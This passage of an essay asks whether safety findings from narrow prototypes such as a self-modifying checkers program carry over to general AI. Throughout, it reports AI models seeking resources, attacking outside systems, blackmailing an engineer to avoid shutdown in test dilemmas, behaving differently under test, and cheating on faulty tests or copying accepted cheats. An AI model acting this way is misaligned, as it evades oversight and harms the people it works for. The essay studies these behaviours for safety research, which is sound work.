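The incidents come closer to Omohundro's prediction that a system will seek resources. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, and it looked for money to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free email service. It sought means outside its task, as Omohundro expected, but Anthropic does not report that it sought money for anything else. In some cases the models tried to stop the exercise, and the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task. This behaviour does not look like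 a general drive to keep running or to accumulate resources. But a stock of money or computers is useful mainly over many tasks, and each run had only one.

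## When results from narrow systems carry over to general ones

Researchers have not yet seen a narrow program, such as one that plays checkers, rewrite itself into a general one, so predictions about general systems based on narrow prototypes are arguments by analogy. Philosophers of science have worked out some rules for making such arguments well.

### How to judge an analogy

Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, divided analogies into three parts in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her main example is the model of a gas as a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that molecules share with the balls, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the properties that they don't share, such as colour. The neutral analogy contains the properties that nobody has yet sorted into either group. Hesse thought the neutral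 analogy made a model useful, because a physicist can predict that molecules share one of these properties with the balls and then test the prediction.

She also set two conditions for such a prediction. In the model, the property must be causally connected to features that both systems share, and the known differences between the systems must not remove anything essential to that connection. Samuel's oscillating weights meet both conditions, since a general system can make the same faulty comparison between old and new scores. The fact that his program never accessed a network fails the second condition, because the program had no command for doing so and a general agent usually has one.

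Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann argue in *Understanding (with) Toy Models* (2018) that what people can understand from a very simple model, known to be false, depends on whether it is based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of the solar system with one planet leaves out almost everything, but astronomers can use Newton's mechanics to work out how much each omission matters, so the model can explain how the planet actually moves. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is not based on such a theory. Its households move across a board whenever too few of their neighbours are like them, and even mild preferences produce divided neighbourhoods. The model shows how a city could become segregated, but not that any real city did so for this reason.

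Most toy models of self-improvement resemble Schelling's, because nobody has a well-confirmed theory of how a trained system comes to have goals. Armstrong's camera-blocking robot, for example, shows how a planner could come to interfere with its supervisor. The digit networks that passed on a skill through meaningless outputs are closer to the planet example, because the standard mathematics of gradient descent explains the effect and indicates when it should fade. Researchers still have to measure something in a general system to learn how it behaves, and a prototype often helps them decide what to measure.

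### One checkers program

Somebody might want to use a checkers program that modifies itself to predict the behaviour of a language-model agent that handles a company's letters and accounts, and rewrites its own code and instructions to get better at the job. The checkers program starts out much like Samuel's. It uses 16 features from his list of 38, and can change which ones it uses, their weights, its search depth and how fast it learns. It plays each changed version against the current one for 400 games and keeps the change if the new version wins more than 55 per cent of them.

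| Positive: both systems have it | Negative: the checkers program lacks it | Neutral: unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator that decides which changes survive | Actions that reach beyond its task | Whether improvement speeds up or levels off |
| Versions that inherit the faults of earlier ones | A score that only approximates what people want | Whether a fault that people remove comes back in another form |
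| A score that depends partly on memory and processor time | Any representation of the people testing it | Whether losses too small to notice add up over many changes |
| More possible versions than anyone can inspect | The ability to write whatever change it can describe | Whether changes that exploit the evaluator become more common as the system gets better |

The neutral column is a list of possible experiments. For example, a researcher could remove a fault from the checkers program, let it make another thousand changes and see whether an equivalent fault appears. KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring suggests that one might. The researcher would then need to find out why. If the fault came back because the evaluator never tests for it, the accounting agent could have the same problem, since its evaluator also has blind spots. If it came back because the 38 features cannot express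 a formula without the fault, the result applies only to the checkers program.

### Which way the differences mislead

The rules of checkers settle who has won, and winning is what the designers want. The accounting agent's evaluator might be a manager who rates its letters. This makes the prototype look safer than the real case, because any evaluator that picks the highest scorer also picks errors in the scoring. Suppose the proposed changes differ in true value with a standard deviation of T, and the evaluator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of E. If both follow a normal distribution, the share of a change's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

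T² / (T² + E²).

Over 400 games of checkers, luck produces an error with a standard deviation (E) of about 2.5 percentage points. If true differences in skill have a standard deviation (T) of 5 points, 80 per cent of a measured advantage is real, and with 1,600 games this rises to 94 per cent. If managers instead rate letters written by a general system, they may prefer letters that sound confident, whether or not they are right. If this preference produces an error of 10 points and T is still 5, only 20 per cent of the advantage is real, and more ratings from the same managers will not help. A steadily rising score in checkers therefore does not support the conclusion that a general system with a rising score is getting better at what people want.

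A closed domain can make self-improving systems seem safer or more dangerous than they would be in general use. The checkers program looks safer because it has nothing outside the board to damage or acquire, so its harmlessness cannot show that a general system would leave other people's property alone. A closed domain also makes self-improvement look faster, and in that respect more dangerous. An agent that has to wait three months to find out whether a customer pays cannot learn at AlphaGo Zero's speed, so training times in games do not directly predict how fast it would improve.

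The checkers program cannot represent a test, so it behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A general model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, so the prototype makes testing look more reliable than it is. A general model may even behave worse in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings less often in tests than in comparable real use. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so a test of this kind can help to compare two models even when it gives the wrong rate of misconduct for both. OpenAI also found that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so this problem is likely to grow as models become more capable.

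A checkers program that scores positions with 16 features chosen from 38 can choose them in about 22 billion ways, and its designer knows in advance that none of the resulting formulas will open a file. A text of 1,000 ordinary characters can take about 10¹⁹⁷⁸ forms, and some of them are programs that open files. The prototype looks safer because its space of possible changes is smaller, so finding that no change did any harm there doesn't show that such changes would be harmless in a general system. The evidence is limited even within one space. If a researcher checks 3,000 randomly chosen changes and finds nothing harmful, the true share of harmful changes could still be about 1 in 1,000, so a system that tried 100,000 might make about a hundred harmful ones. This estimate also assumes that changes are chosen at random, which is no longer true once a system gets better at designing them.

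Finally, mistakes in checkers do little harm. When Samuel's weights began to oscillate, he stopped the machine, found the cause and started again. Successful repairs like this make self-improvement look safer, but they are little evidence that people could repair a general system before its mistakes did lasting harm. Low stakes can also make a language model look more dangerous. Critics of the Palisade experiment argued that a model might tamper with a chess game because it took the game for a puzzle, and that it might behave better with real accounts. That is a fair point about the game, but the models in the cybersecurity incidents kept treating real companies as part of an exercise, which is a reason not to rely on models behaving better when the stakes are real.

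Another difference mostly favours general systems. A gridworld agent knows nothing about people, so if its reward leaves out a vase, it has no other reason to spare it. In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts how training on huge amounts of human writing then gave language models much of this understanding without anybody having to put it into a reward. An agent in a toy world therefore seems more likely than a language model to break things through ignorance. However, understanding what people want does not make a system act on it. Many models in CheatBench cheated less when told not to, which suggests that at least some of them could have been more careful without being told.

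### Whether to learn from weak systems

If mistakes do little harm in weak systems but could do great harm in strong ones, it would be best to make most of them early. Researchers disagree about how much of what they need to know can be learned this way. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, and Pei Wang, who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Temple University, argued about this over two weeks in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012).

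Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An adaptive system derives new goals from its beliefs, which depend on its experience, so it may end up pursuing goals quite different from those its designers gave it. Even with fixed goals, it could do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Wang concluded that safety would come mainly from education, by which he meant controlling what the system experiences, especially in its early years. Nobody could prove a theory of such education in advance, so researchers would have to learn most of it from "baby AGIs", much as parents learn by raising children.

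Muehlhauser agreed that experience would change a system's intermediate goals, but thought Omohundro had identified a reason for an advanced system to preserve its final ones. He imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to finish the game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes. People could not predict its moves, but they could be fairly confident that it would finish in time. The hard part was giving a machine a goal that people would really want it to achieve. Much of that work, such as finding out what people's preferences are, could begin before anyone knew how to build an AGI. He also questioned Pei Wang's principle that more research on everything would bring more safety, asking whether it applied to research on making bird flu deadlier.

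Neither position gives much support to the checkers program. Pei Wang said that a system with a fixed goal, fixed knowledge and fixed resources could be safe, but would be like an ordinary computer and not intelligent. On his view, a narrow program is the wrong thing to study because a baby AGI has to be both small and general. Muehlhauser's open problems need philosophy and theory more than prototypes.

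A stronger objection to learning by building is that success with weak systems may create false confidence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it is strong enough to get away with it. Passing a test is evidence that a system is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy one could fail it. Suppose a developer thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be untrustworthy but too weak to do harm. The system would have a perfect record in either case, so after 1,000 clean tests the odds are still even. But if an untrustworthy system would fail one test in 100, its chance of passing all 1,000 would be only about 0.00004, and a clean record would be very good evidence of trustworthiness.

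The objection is stronger for self-improving systems, because testing one might end in its release. The system could become more capable during the trial and escape in a way its testers had not foreseen. If it were then too strong to stop, there would be no second attempt. According to Transformer, for most of the 2010s many people who worked on AI expected that they might have to get alignment right the first time or face extinction.

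Defenders of building and testing have a good reply to the point about false confidence, which is that researchers can create a bad system on purpose and check whether their tests catch it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic works on such systems, which are real models deliberately made to misbehave. They are called "model organisms", after the fruit flies and other simple species that biologists study. If a test fails to catch a model known to be deceptive, its clean results on other models are little evidence that those models are safe. On the point about trial runs, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied that developers have been able to fail many times and learn from it. He does not expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth.

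People who worry about the critical case answer that experience so far comes from systems humans can still check. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, favours improving safeguards step by step with each model, yet calls the present "easy mode" because models are not really superhuman. Recent models do surpass people at many tasks, including some famous mathematical problems, but people or proof checkers can still verify those results. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to fail once models' general abilities far exceed people's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current language models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

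Whether results carry over depends largely on whether behaviour changes smoothly as ability improves, and toy worlds show that it can change abruptly. With the invented numbers for Armstrong's robot, a developer who lengthened its search one move at a time, starting at 20, would see 14 well-behaved versions before one that blocked the camera. The developer could have calculated this threshold beforehand by adding up the robot's rewards and costs. Gradually strengthening weak systems until one misbehaves is therefore a poor way to find a threshold. Weak systems are much more useful when they help researchers develop a theory of what sets the threshold, which they can then test on systems still safely below it.

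### Direct tests of transfer in 2026

Several experiments have measured how well results from one setting hold in another. They used language models, which were already general, so they do not show what would happen if a checkers program became general. But a result that does not transfer between two settings for the same model is unlikely to transfer from a narrow system to a general one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and all showed the model resisting temptation. Misconduct in the test fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3 per cent, and to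 about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

They then trained the model on examples less like the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of lookalike dilemmas. It also gave better results in a separate, automated audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the lookalikes had not helped. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent.

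For someone building a prototype, this is a reason not to pick training cases for their resemblance to the final test. A good score may show only that the system has learned the test, in which case it is no longer evidence about anything else. Kutasov and colleagues saw this in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had trained on dilemmas similar to those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A self-improving system could easily create the same problem for itself. If its evaluator includes a fixed safety test and it tries thousands of changes, it will keep those that pass, whether or not they make it safer in other respects. A second test that never influences which changes are kept would help reveal this.

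More varied training data also helped. Most of Anthropic's training conversations had contained no tools. When descriptions of tools were added, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though it did not need to use the tools. Moving the coin in a few training levels had helped similarly in CoinRun. However, the experiments in "Teaching Claude Why" mainly used small and medium-sized models, and nobody has systematic evidence that the methods will work as well on much larger ones.

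Identical behaviour in a narrow task can also hide different tendencies. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues gave two copies of a model identical training to prefer certain cheeses. One copy had first read documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. After the training, the first leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion. A tester who asked only about cheese would have found no difference. Similarly, two checkers programs with identical results might become very different systems if extended beyond checkers, and testing them on more games of checkers would not reveal the difference.

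Bad habits learned in narrow training can also spread to other behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, summarise a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. So if a small prototype learns to game its score, the fault may not be confined to that task, at least if the prototype is a language model. This doesn't apply to a program like Samuel's, which has no other behaviour for the habit to spread to.

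Habits picked up without any training seem to carry over less widely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass all of them. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

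To see whether the habit lasted, Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of teammates' work. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted also cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. With 84 conversations in each group, the difference is far too large to be luck. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. With at most 168 agents in each group, the standard error of the difference is at least 5 points, so this gap could easily be chance. Like the earlier problems, the new ones were programming problems with a faulty test, so the two tasks were much more alike than checkers and accounting are.

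The result did not hold for every problem or model either. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent cheated in every round, cheating spread widely on one problem. On another, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 cases, counting each agent once per round. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while several OpenAI models often copied the cheat. A prototype that used one problem and one model could have shown cheating spreading widely or not at all, depending on which problem and model it used.

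Vaid also shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether it works alone or in a team, a difference the checkers table leaves out. Most prototypes run alone, but the models in Vaid behaved very differently in the two settings, even with the same weights and rules. This matters for systems with an archive, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, because rejecting bad entries may not be enough. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Designers of a prototype with an archive could test whether deleting a rejected cheat works better than labelling it.

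Some evidence suggests that remedies can carry over too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

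This is close to what supporters of prototypes hope for, since a remedy tested on a small model still worked on a larger one. But it concerns faults that people could already describe and measure, which is the easier part of the problem. The increase in size was also modest, at 4.7 times. Three such increases would make a model about 100 times larger. If each increase kept 90 per cent of the remedy's effect, 73 per cent would remain after all three, but if each kept only half, about 12 per cent would. Measuring the loss at several sizes would show which rate is closer before anyone relied on the remedy in a very large model.

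Experience with the largest models is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with "Teaching Claude Why", which found that some kinds of training generalise much further than others. But it suggests that developers still need to demonstrate broad transfer each time, even when they know their own models well and have tried hard to achieve it.

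It is also becoming harder to check from the outside whether a mechanism found in a prototype is at work in a large model. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to examine a model's internal activity. Vaid did this to find out why agents copied accepted cheats, using a detector trained to recognise statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 1 meant explicit permission, the detector averaged 0.49 when a cheat was labelled "accepted" and 0.35 when the same cheat had no label. This fits the idea that the label works as permission, although the margins of error overlap. But the detector was used on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Most of the experiments used a much more capable OpenAI model whose internal activity Vaid did not examine, so the explanation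 for that model rests partly on an analogy with the smaller one.
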